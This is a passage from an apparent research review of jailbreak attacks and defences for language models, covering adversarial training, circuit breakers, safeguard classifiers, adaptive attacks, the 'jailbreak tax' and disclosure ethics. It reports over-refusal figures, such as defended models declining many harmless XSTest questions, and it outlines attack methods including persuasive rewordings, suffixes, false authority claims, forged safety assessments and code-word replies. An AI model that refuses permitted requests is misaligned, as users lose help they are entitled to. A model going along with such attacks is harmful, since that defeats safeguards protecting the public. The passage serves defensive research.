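Here x is a harmful request and N(x) is the set of its altered versions. The loss L is high when the model is likely to answer and low when it is likely to refuse. The maximum is the loss on the most damaging alteration, and E averages over many requests. Nobody can search every alteration, so in practice N(x) contains only the alterations that one or two attack methods produce.

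Paulus and colleagues used AdvPrompter, the helper model that writes readable suffixes, to generate 2,000 adversarial prompts for each of two models, Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B, and fine-tuned the models to refuse them. With six attempts per request, AdvPrompter's success rate on new requests fell from 81.8% to 3.8% on Vicuna and from 93.3% to 1.9% on Mistral. Scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell by no more than 0.3 points.

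The models had learned to refuse one particular attacker. When Paulus and colleagues retrained AdvPrompter against the repaired models, it recovered to about a third of its effectiveness against the originals. MMLU also doesn't measure over-refusal, because a model can do well on an exam and still refuse harmless requests, such as explaining how to torch a crème brûlée.

*MixAT* (2025) provides a better test because it compares models trained on suffixes with models trained on persuasive rewordings. The table gives results for Zephyr-7B, a small open model. The last column shows how often the model answered questions in XSTest, a set of harmless questions that sound dangerous.

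| Extra training | Persuasive prompts succeed | GCG succeeds | At least one attack succeeds | Harmless questions answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.5% | 85.0% | 100.0% | 98.8% |
| GCG suffixes (R2D2) | 65.0% | 0.0% | 77.5% | 33.6% |
| Persuasive rewordings | 2.5% | 55.0% | 77.5% | 94.0% |
| MixAT | 0.0% | 12.5% | 15.0% | 74.0% |
| MixAT and GCG suffixes | 0.0% | 2.5% | 7.5% | 56.4% |

Training on one method gave only modest protection against the other. Training on suffixes stopped every suffix attack in testing, but persuasion still worked on nearly two thirds of requests, which a developer who tested only suffixes would have missed.

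MixAT, the paper's own method, starts from persuasive rewordings and shifts their embeddings slightly in whatever direction makes a harmful answer more likely. The shifted embeddings match no real text, but finding them takes much less computing than finding suffixes, and training on them made the model more resistant to GCG as well. Adding real suffixes to the training helped a little more but took about eight times as much computing.

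A small model can learn to withstand most attacks of both kinds, but it then refuses too many questions that it should answer. MixAT reduced the success rate of persuasion on Llama-3-8B from 45% to zero, but the share of XSTest questions that the model answered fell from 98% to 40%, which few companies would accept in a chatbot they released.

Even then, the protection may not extend far beyond the training examples. In *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*, Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues point out that adversarially trained models still fail when someone merely changes a request's tense or translates it. They argue that the training covers too little of the range of ordinary language.

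### Circuit breakers

Zou, Phan and their co-authors tried to avoid the problem of coverage. Countless prompts can lead to the same harmful answer, but the model has to represent that answer internally to write it. Their method, circuit breaking, disrupts those representations. If a jailbroken restaurant assistant began to recite the recipe, the disruption would turn its text into a refusal or nonsense.

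The training uses harmful text and harmless conversations. Write h₀ for the original model's internal state and h for the state of the model in training. The two losses are

harmful text: max(0, cos(h, h₀))
harmless text: ‖h − h₀‖

The first loss is zero when the new state is perpendicular to the old one, which leaves little of the original representation. The second is zero when the state has not changed.

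On Mistral-7B, this cut GCG's success rate from 88.7% to 11.2% and PAIR's from 69.5% to 23.3%. On Llama-3-8B, GCG's rate fell from 44.5% to 2.5% and PAIR's from 18.7% to 7.5%. Supplying the opening of a harmful answer, which exploits the shallowness of refusal training, worked on 3.3% of requests to Llama, down from 84.9%. Neither model's MT-bench score fell by as much as 0.1 points out of ten.

To limit over-refusal, Zou and colleagues included XSTest among the harmless training examples, so a good XSTest score would no longer show that the model handles unfamiliar harmless questions well.

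A month later, *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers* (Schwinn, 2024) reported a 100% success rate against the same models. Schwinn altered the embeddings directly, which nobody can do through a chat window, and acknowledged that the result might not carry over to ordinary jailbreaks. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) also reached 100%, but with ordinary text.

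### Reasoning about the rules

In late 2024 OpenAI introduced deliberative alignment, which teaches a model the text of the developer's safety policy and trains it to reason through the relevant rules before it replies. OpenAI reported that this made its o-series reasoning models harder to jailbreak and less likely to refuse harmless requests. Adversarial training on small models has usually improved one of these and worsened the other.

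Having a model write several paragraphs about a request before it replies should help, because the model then depends less on the first few tokens of its reply. It may also detect that a customer is flattering it, and Meincke and Shapiro observed that compliance falls sharply when a model does.

But a model that reasons correctly from a false premise can still reach the wrong answer. If the policy lets kitchen staff have the recipe, and the assistant believes a customer who falsely claims to be the new sous-chef, it can apply the policy correctly and still give the recipe away.

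Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) report in *AI Security Leaderboard*, published by the research nonprofit FAR.AI, that models are generally harder to jailbreak at higher reasoning levels. They suggest that the model has more opportunity to notice something suspicious, and that a separate monitor has more reasoning to examine. If the second explanation is right, part of the protection comes from a system outside the model.

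The best evidence that commercial models can withstand both methods comes from Luo and Han, who gave attackers up to 80 queries per request to Claude Sonnet 4. Persuasive prompts succeeded on 3% of requests, while simply repeating the plain request succeeded on 9%. GCG suffixes, with 15 queries, succeeded on 2%, compared with 5% for the plain request. Anthropic had evidently dealt with both attacks in their published forms, but outsiders again can't tell how much of this came from training. A template that disguises the request still succeeded on 60%.

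### How a classifier reads a conversation

A safeguard classifier can read the request, the reply or both. *Constitutional Classifiers*, a 2025 Anthropic paper by Sharma, Tong and colleagues, describes a system with one classifier for the request and another for the reply. The input classifier can stop a request before the model answers. The output classifier estimates, after every token the model writes, how likely the complete reply is to be harmful, and the software cuts the reply off if the estimate passes a threshold.

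An output classifier is well suited to both kinds of jailbreak because it checks only the recipe the model writes, not the suffix or the story about the grandmother. An attacker therefore has to make the model write the recipe in a form the classifier won't detect, which is a different task from getting the model to write it at all.

The name "constitutional" refers to a list of rules in plain language. For chemical weapons, the rules permit subjects such as school chemistry and common medicines, and forbid subjects such as obtaining restricted chemicals. A language model without safety training writes example requests and replies under each rule. These examples are then translated and paraphrased, or combined with known jailbreaks, and the classifiers are trained on the results. The rules about permitted content matter as much as the prohibitions, because the classifier learns from them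 what to let through.

This approach works best for content that nobody should receive, whatever their reasons. It works less well for requests where the right answer depends on who is asking, which are also the requests where persuasion helps an attacker most.

### The test of Anthropic's classifiers

Sharma and colleagues offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single strategy that works on nearly all the forbidden questions in a field. They invited 405 people, of whom about 183 actively took part, and estimate that these testers spent more than 3,000 hours trying. The testers submitted 113 reports, but none described a jailbreak that got answers to all ten test questions with at least half the detail an unprotected model gave.

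That prototype also refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, so Anthropic could not have used it. Sharma and colleagues then built a more practical version and tested it with automatically generated jailbreaks. The classifiers cut the share of jailbreaks that succeeded from 86% to less than 5%. They also raised refusals of ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points and the computation needed to run the model by 23.7%.

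The two results come from different systems. Human testers spent thousands of hours trying to break one version, which withstood their attacks but was unusable. The same testers had not tried to break the usable version.

Sharma and colleagues also compared training and classifiers on a sample of prompts from the bounty programme. A model without safety training gave harmful replies to about 16% of the prompts. Safety training reduced this only to about 14%, while adding an input classifier reduced it to 2% and adding both classifiers to 0.5%. The starting figure was low, probably because many testers had altered the questions until they were nearly harmless. The classifiers reduced harmful replies far more than training did, even though the testers had written these prompts to get past the classifiers, which should have put the classifiers at a disadvantage.

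### A cheaper successor

In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) found two weaknesses in the earlier design. An attacker could scatter a request through a longer text, or have the model reply in code words. If the model calls onions "lanterns", the recipe looks harmless to a classifier that reads only the reply.

Their answer was an exchange classifier, which reads the reply together with the prompt. To save computation, they then put a cheap classifier in front of it, so that the expensive one had to examine only suspicious conversations. In the final version, the cheap stage is a linear probe, which calculates

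p(harmful) = σ(w · h + b)

where h is the protected model's internal state, w and b are numbers set in training, and σ converts the result into a probability. The model has already computed h in order to write its reply, so the probe costs almost nothing. It passed about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage.

Cunningham and colleagues counted a vulnerability as serious if one attack got sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of eight test questions.

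| System | Computing cost (earlier design = 100) | Serious vulnerabilities per million attempts | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier design | 100 | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Two stages | 27.8 | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Two stages with a probe | 3.5 | 5.1 | 0.050% |

The final version clearly needs much less computation, and it refuses far fewer ordinary requests than the 2025 system. Among a million such requests, the 2025 system would have refused about 3,800 more than the model alone, while the final version refuses about 500.

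The gain in robustness is less certain. The last figure in the third column comes from a single vulnerability in about 198,000 attempts. By chance alone, the true rate could be more than five times as high, which would make it higher than the earlier design's.

A probe also falls between the two views of defence, because it is a separate classifier but relies on what the protected model has already computed about the conversation. Zhao and colleagues found that a model's internal signal for harmfulness usually remains when a persuasive prompt succeeds. This may help to explain why probes work, since a probe can act on that signal even when the model answers the request.

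Developers outside Anthropic can combine classifiers that anyone can download. Luo and Han tested three such combinations, one of which also included a reminder in the prompt, on GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. The combinations reduced the success of five attacks, two of them based on suffixes, by 85% to 100%. The lightest combination refused 1.2% of the harmless XSTest questions, and the others refused 7% to 8%. Luo and Han chose the five attacks for their success against undefended models, and did not include the persuasive method of Zeng and colleagues.

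### Attackers who know the defence

Nasr and colleagues, who include researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, think that tests of this kind prove little because attackers will adapt to a defence, and that researchers should do the same. They designed an adaptive attack for each of 12 published defences, most with originally reported attack success rates near zero. Most of the adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time.

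The defences failed whether they worked through prompts, training or filters. Attacks got past an optimised safety prompt in 98% of cases, three of the four detectors in more than 90%, and PIGuard, the most resistant detector, in 71%. Nasr and colleagues also ran a contest with more than 500 participants. On a selected group of tests, the automatic search succeeded 69% of the time, while the participants collectively succeeded on every test.

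This is strong evidence that a defence should not be trusted just because old attacks fail against it, but weaker evidence about Anthropic's classifiers, which were not among the 12 defences tested. Three of the four detectors were small models, and the search had access to each detector's confidence score, which a chatbot would not show its users. Most of the tests also involved instructions hidden in documents or tool results, and only two of the defences were meant mainly to stop jailbreaks.

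Larger classifiers can also be bypassed. Experts working outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for Cunningham and colleagues' two-stage system before the probe was added, though they needed substantial effort and automated tools. Automated search has also bypassed classifiers that companies had deployed.

### Whether raising the cost is enough

Nasr and colleagues deliberately tested whether an attacker with ample resources could break a defence. They don't regard a defence as truly secure if a day's work on a cluster of processors can break it, which is the right standard for someone who needs a guarantee.

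A chatbot company may aim only to stop the many would-be attackers who have little skill, money or patience. Each failed attempt also gives the company another chance to notice them. Nasr and colleagues partly accept this argument and recommend detectors as a useful but limited way to stop unsophisticated attacks.

FAR.AI has tried to measure this cost in dollars. In July 2026, Timm and colleagues combined 67 known jailbreak techniques, including false claims of authority, into 1,000 random attacks and 500 chosen by an expert. They tested these on requests about cyberattacks and about chemical, biological, nuclear and explosive weapons. They called an attack universal if it succeeded on more than 75% of the requests in at least one field.

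| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Among 500 expert attacks | Estimated cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |

FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), stresses that an attacker refused by one model can try another. Making Fable 5 more expensive to break protects the public much less while Grok 4.5 costs only $58 to break. The announcement also says the gap can be fixed, because other developers already use defences against every kind of attack that worked. Timm and colleagues recommend several independent layers of defence that separately check the request, the model's reasoning, its internal state and the reply.

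The $14,000 figure is a statistical lower bound, because the team found no universal jailbreak whose cost they could calculate. It also applies only to fixed attacks, because Timm and colleagues left out GCG and other methods that revise an attack in response to the target, although they consider these particularly effective against the best-defended models.

Their judge also missed 23.6% of the successful jailbreaks that people identified. At that error rate, an attack that worked on 90% of requests would score about 69% and would not count as universal. The totals for Grok and Gemini are therefore probably too low, and the zeros for the other two models don't rule out a fairly reliable jailbreak.

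Fable 5's result in FAR.AI's test is compatible with Franco's finding that tree search jailbroke the model on 5% of requests. FAR.AI looked for a single attack that would work across a whole field, while Franco counted any request that yielded a harmful reply. FAR.AI also tested only the fields where developers have worked hardest on safeguards, whereas Franco found Fable 5 weakest on misinformation. A company can protect one subject very well with a classifier and still rely mainly on training for the others.

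The argument that defenses help by making jailbreaks harder to find is weakest when attackers share their work. One person can spend months finding a universal jailbreak and then post it where anyone can copy it. The added difficulty helps only if the developer also finds and blocks the jailbreaks people publish.

*Security Stress Test* (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, 2026) reports FAR.AI's test of DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The model refused every harmful request made directly, but a jailbreak posted on social media for an earlier DeepSeek model worked every time without changes and took about 15 minutes of effort. A false claim of special authority and a fake safety assessment placed at the start of the model's reply each succeeded 99.6% of the time.

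The fake assessment also exposes a risk in policy reasoning. If a model relies on its own earlier judgement that a request is safe, an attacker who can forge that judgement may control the answer.

Struppek and colleagues tested the model through DeepSeek's own service, where the company could add classifiers. But DeepSeek also publishes the model's weights, so it can't fix copies that people have already downloaded, and anyone who runs a copy can leave the classifiers out. Protection for open models therefore has to come from training, even though the evidence for training is weaker.

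Companies that keep their weights private can delay a release until they have better safeguards. According to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, one leading developer had recently delayed a launch to add stronger protection against biological and cyber misuse. The most robust safeguards FAR.AI tested took more than a year of steady investment in layered defences.

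## What the elicited content is worth, and whether to publish the methods

Safeguards that take more than a year to build are worth the effort only if jailbroken answers can do real harm. It is reasonable to doubt that they can, because much of their content is already public and a jailbroken model may give poor answers.

### Content that is already public

Zeng and colleagues leave open whether the replies they obtained would do harm in the real world. They point out that anyone can look up drug smuggling online, and that the police need the same information to prevent it.

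*Harmful Prompt Laundering* (2025) offers some evidence that jailbroken replies contain little that is new. The researchers took the most harmful replies they got from several models and used ChatGPT to search for similar real crimes. More than 80% of the replies got the top score for similarity. But this also means the models had not made up their answers, and a method that has already worked for a criminal is more worrying than an invented one.

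Public information can also be hard to use. Someone who finds every relevant fact may not know which to trust or how they fit together, but a chatbot will answer follow-up questions. GAO judged the attack plans its investigators got from chatbots to be feasible. The best test would compare people with a jailbroken model to people with only a search engine, but neither GAO nor *Harmful Prompt Laundering* made that comparison.

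In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from using Fable 5, a leading model, and the related Mythos 5. Anthropic complied by switching both off for everyone. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the government believed that someone had jailbroken Fable 5. Anthropic disputed the value of the jailbroken output. It had seen the technique find a few minor software flaws that were already known, and said other public models could find them without a jailbreak.

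Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing the finding down, but Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security and read the government's report, took a similar view. In her account, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, Fable 5 refused to review insecure code for security problems but agreed to fix it. The testers then turned the fixes into test scripts, partly by hand. Moussouris considers this ordinary defensive work. Fortune (2026) reports that access returned after two weeks, during which the government worked with Anthropic.

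It isn't clear that this was a jailbreak. That depends on whether asking a model to fix code is the same request as asking it to find the flaws. A correct fix reveals where the flaw was, so the two answers overlap. Similarly, a customer could try to get a restaurant's secret onion soup recipe by giving its assistant a faulty version and asking for corrections.

### Measuring the jailbreak tax

The other reason for doubt is that jailbroken answers may be poor. This is hard to check directly, because judging whether instructions for a weapon would work takes expertise, and researchers usually can't see how well the same model would have answered without its safety training.

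Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, avoided both problems by using harmless questions with known answers. They made models refuse questions about mathematics or biology, in some tests with a system prompt and in others by fine-tuning on example refusals. They then jailbroke the models and checked the answers.

For Claude 3.5 Haiku, the researchers relied on the refusals Anthropic had already trained into the model. They reworded school mathematics problems to be about bombs, for example, and Claude refused most of them. Because the strange wording might itself have caused mistakes, they also wrote versions about unicorns and similar things, and kept only the problems Claude solved in that form.

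The jailbreak tax is the share of a model's accuracy that the jailbreak destroys:

tax = (A₀ − A_J) / A₀

Here A₀ is the share of questions the original model gets right, and A_J is the share the jailbroken model gets right of those it answers. Suppose a model normally gets 90 out of 100 questions right. After it has learned to refuse them, a jailbreak gets it to answer 60, and 45 of those answers are correct. A_J is then 75%, and the tax is (90 − 75)/90, or about 17%. The 40 refusals lower the attack success rate but don't affect the tax.

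Nikolić and colleagues tested eight jailbreaks, mainly on Llama 3.1 models. PAIR, in which a helper model keeps rewriting the prompt, reduced accuracy the most. On school mathematics it lowered the 70-billion-parameter Llama's accuracy by up to 91%, which would take it from about 94% correct to about 8%. Other jailbreaks caused almost no loss of accuracy, so the refusal training itself had not damaged the model. On Claude 3.5 Haiku, PAIR and the related tree search TAP got answers more than 99% of the time, but accuracy fell by as much as 26%.

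A wrong answer from a jailbroken model can look correct. In one of Nikolić and colleagues' examples, the model worked through a problem in detail and arrived at 7 kilograms when the correct answer was 20. A judge that rates replies on how specific and convincing they are could easily give it a high score.

How often a jailbreak succeeded had no clear relationship to how much it reduced the model's accuracy, so a high success rate does not indicate how useful the answers are.

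### Stronger models lose less

If jailbreaks always made a model's answers much worse, developers could worry less about them. Nikolić and colleagues found that this loss, called the jailbreak tax, was about as large for the largest Llama model (405 billion parameters) as for the smaller ones. But Zhu and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, found that it shrinks considerably as Claude models become more capable.

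They ran 28 jailbreaks on five sets of multiple-choice questions, mostly about biology. For each jailbreak they tried ten ways of posing the questions and kept the best result, as a determined attacker would. The table gives the share of questions answered correctly by the weakest model and by the strongest, Opus 4.6 at its highest reasoning effort. The jailbroken figures are averages over all the jailbreaks.

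| Question set | Haiku 4.5 | Haiku 4.5, jailbroken | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.6, jailbroken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graduate-level science | 64.6% | 39.1% | 92.4% | 87.3% |
| Biology related to weapons | 82.2% | 55.1% | 89.9% | 87.8% |
| Practical virology | 47.9% | 32.7% | 71.9% | 67.4% |
| Laboratory protocols | 53.7% | 37.5% | 66.7% | 66.7% |
| DNA cloning | 57.6% | 39.7% | 97.0% | 73.2% |

Haiku lost 33.1% of its accuracy on average and Opus lost 7.7%. Nearly two thirds of Opus's loss came from the cloning questions. On the other four sets, it lost only about 3.5% on average.

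Even on cloning, the jailbroken Opus did much better than Haiku did without a jailbreak. An attacker cares about how good the answer is, so a strong model can be more useful than a weak one even if the jailbreak makes it perform worse.

The two studies probably disagree about capability because they used different kinds of jailbreak. Nineteen of Zhu and colleagues' 28 jailbreaks put the question into some kind of code, and stronger models are better at decoding it. The worst attacks in the earlier study had a helper model rewrite the prompt. If the helper leaves a number out of a mathematics problem, no target model can recover it, however capable it is.

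None of the 28 jailbreaks needed a helper model, so the 7.7% figure can't be applied directly to PAIR or to the persuasive prompts of Zeng and colleagues, which both rely on one. How much capability current models lose when jailbroken by persuasive rewording is still largely unknown.

The questions were also only stand-ins for harmful tasks. Claude would have answered them without a jailbreak, so the jailbreaks had no refusal to overcome. Zhu and colleagues assume that the losses would be similar for harmful requests. Answering multiple-choice questions is also much easier than planning and carrying out a project.

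A preliminary test suggests that jailbreaks reduce a model's performance more on longer tasks. Zhu and colleagues tested a version of Opus 4.6 without the usual refusals as an agent on open-ended biology problems, where it used tools and delegated parts of the work. Nine jailbreaks cut its score by 40% on average. But these jailbreaks were designed for single questions, and an attacker who adapted them to agents might lose less performance.

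Zhu and colleagues advise developers not to count on jailbroken models giving poor answers when they argue that a model is safe to release. This advice seems right, particularly since it makes their own employer's task harder. Nikolić and colleagues suggest that developers give researchers access to models without safety training. Researchers could then measure how much jailbreaks degrade answers on tasks that really are harmful, in fields such as cybersecurity where they can check the results.

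### Why a suffix costs so little

GCG suffixes barely reduce the quality of answers from any of the Claude models, including Haiku. The simplest explanation is that a suffix leaves the question unchanged, so the model doesn't have to decode anything or work out which part of a long story is the request.

Other results from Zhu and colleagues fit this explanation. Models tended to lose more accuracy when a jailbreak added more tokens, with a rank correlation of 0.69, and suffixes are usually short. The perplexity of the prompt had no significant effect, so gibberish doesn't seem to harm an answer in itself.

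The answers may stay good because the model can attend to the question again as it writes each later token, even though a suffix can dominate its attention just before the reply begins. The affirmative opening that GCG aims for also repeats the request, which may help. Neither study tested these explanations.

The suffixes may also have had no effect. Zhu and colleagues used ready-made suffixes and measured accuracy loss separately from whether a jailbreak worked. A suffix that has no effect on a model won't reduce its accuracy, but it won't overcome a refusal either.

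The earlier study is useful here because its models did refuse the questions. GCG's suffixes and TAP's rewordings succeeded about equally often on school mathematics but lowered accuracy by very different amounts, with TAP's among the largest drops. So a suffix that gets past refusal seems to leave most of the model's ability intact, at least on Llama.

How much a persuasive message degrades the answer probably depends on whether the question stays intact. A customer who tells the story about the grandmother and then asks plainly for the soup recipe has given the assistant everything it needs. If the helper model turns the whole request into a reminiscence, the assistant may reply with its own reminiscence and leave out the quantities. Zhu and colleagues' role-play templates kept the question word for word, and such jailbreaks reduced performance by less than 10% on models from Sonnet 4 upwards.

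A developer could also try to raise the tax on purpose. *Training with Honeypots* (Pandey, Jin and colleagues, 2026) proposes changing how models fail under attack. In its example, a chatbot cheerfully agrees to explain how to write hate mail and then recommends invisible stamps that exist only on Tuesdays. Most attackers would notice that this is nonsense. Subtler false answers would fool more of them, but would also mislead any honest user whose question triggered them by mistake.

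### What researchers publish and what they withhold

If a jailbreak can produce good answers, publishing it carries some risk. Before releasing *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* in 2023, Zou and colleagues shared preliminary results with OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic. They printed only fragments of their suffixes but released the code for finding new ones. Specific suffixes were the easiest part for developers to block, and the code would remain useful after they did.

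Zou and colleagues defended full disclosure by arguing that their techniques were simple and had appeared in similar forms before, and that any dedicated team would have found them. They thought the added harm was small because hand-written jailbreaks were already circulating, though they expected the risk to grow as models began to act on their own.

Zeng and colleagues made nearly the opposite choice. They published their list of persuasion techniques but withheld the trained helper model, and researchers have to apply for the data. They argue that the list alone is fairly safe because most people find persuasion hard and would struggle to turn many harmful requests into successful prompts.

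That seems to conflict with the rest of the paper, which warns that ordinary users can jailbreak models by talking to them naturally. The two claims are compatible if one person can occasionally persuade a chatbot but only a program can do it thousands of times. In that case, the helper model was the right thing to withhold.

However, withholding the helper made the original results harder to check, as the HarmBench tests showed, and didn't stop other researchers from building their own.

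Attackers may no longer need to train their own model to write jailbreaks. The Center for AI Safety's *Diffusion LLMs for Adversarial Attack Generation* reports that jailbreaks written by a small model anyone can download worked on GPT-5 for 53% of harmful goals. If public models can do this, withholding a model trained to write jailbreaks protects less than it did in 2024.

Many researchers disclose their methods with some restrictions. *Scalable and Transferable Black-Box Jailbreaks for Language Models via Persona Modulation* (2023) explains its method in general terms but leaves out the prompts and the details of how to create them. For *GPTFUZZER* (2023), a study of automatically generated jailbreak templates, the researchers told developers first and shared the templates only for research.

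The argument that a technique is already known can support different decisions. Zou and colleagues used it to justify releasing their code. *ADVERSA* (2026), a study of longer conversations, used it to justify not telling the developers, because the framings that worked were already well documented. It still withheld the exact prompts, since these might help an attacker and would add little for other researchers.

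### Whether defenders or attackers gain more

The main argument for publishing is that developers can't fix a weakness they don't know about. They also need realistic attacks to train and test against. Automatic methods are particularly useful for this, and the Center for AI Safety points out that these methods make it easier to produce training data for classifiers that detect attacks.

Publishing GCG's code has helped researchers test defences. Researchers have trained models to resist its suffixes, and Anthropic's staff were still using it in their research three years after its publication. Without the code, each group would have had to rebuild the attack, and a weak rebuild might have made a defence look strong.

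Attackers can use a published method on the day it appears, while a developer may need months to retrain a model.

Criminals clearly find jailbreaks worth having. *Кому Claude, а кому — соучастник* (Antipov, 2026), a Russian news report, describes cybercriminals testing and sharing a way around Claude's restrictions that a hacker had turned into a commercial service. This is evidence against the view that jailbroken answers are worthless, but it doesn't show that academic publication helped, because criminals can invent jailbreaks or copy them from social media.

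*Validity-Aware Jailbreak Evaluation for Large Language Models* (2026) acknowledges that an automated judge that recognises workable answers would give attackers more precise feedback for improving their prompts, but argues that defenders benefit more because they need to know which weaknesses are real.

The case for publishing is weaker for a small variation on a known attack. In a 2025 essay for ICLR Blogposts, Javier Rando complains that most new jailbreak papers only raise the success rate a little. Researchers already know that models can be jailbroken with fiction, for example, so they learn almost nothing from another fictional scenario. Rando notes that people still test defences with the original GCG, not its slightly improved successors.

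Colleagues replied that even minor work trains people who may later make important discoveries. Rando largely agrees but would rather these people trained on more promising problems. By this standard the first papers on suffixes and persuasion were worth publishing, because each described a kind of weakness that earlier work had mostly missed. Researchers will learn much less from the hundredth persuasive template than from the first, though it may help an attacker about as much.

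### What developers fixed after disclosure

The case for disclosure is harder to make because developers don't fix every weakness that researchers report. They do seem to block particular attacks, and Zou and colleagues expected their printed examples to stop working. But small changes of wording can make a blocked attack work again, as they did after OpenAI's update of November 2023.

Rando expects this pattern because a patch for one attack leaves the underlying weakness in place. In 2023, Zou and colleagues doubted that anyone could fully solve the problem they had found. Nearly three years later, Willison wondered whether Anthropic had ever dealt with that class of attack, and thought its classifiers might be relevant.

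Some researchers say that companies don't even fix the exact prompts they receive. iGuRu.gr's *Anthropic* (2026) describes a security researcher who reported two Claude jailbreaks to Anthropic. The company marked both as resolved, but the researcher says that one still worked months later with the same prompts, and that Anthropic did not answer emails about it. This is one person's account of one attack, but a company ought to be able to block a prompt it has been sent.

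Companies also differ in how they respond to disclosures. *Arbitrary Cipher Attacks Against Large Language Models Do Not Require Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that its researchers wrote to Anthropic's safety address in April 2026 and again in May, and received no meaningful feedback. OpenAI replied within days and passed the findings to the teams responsible. A prompt reply does not mean the weakness has been fixed, though, and the researchers call such weaknesses "inherently complex to fix".

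In the Fable 5 case, by contrast, all users lost access to the model for about two weeks because a narrow technique reached the US government, although Anthropic maintained that the technique had produced nothing harmful. If companies ignore private reports while governments react this strongly, researchers have a reason to take their findings to a government first.

Private reporting can work better when a company pays for it. Most of the 28 jailbreaks in Zhu and colleagues' study came from Anthropic's bug bounty programme or expert testers at government institutes. Anthropic could study how much each attack worsened Claude's answers, and the published paper describes the attacks only briefly and omits the full templates.
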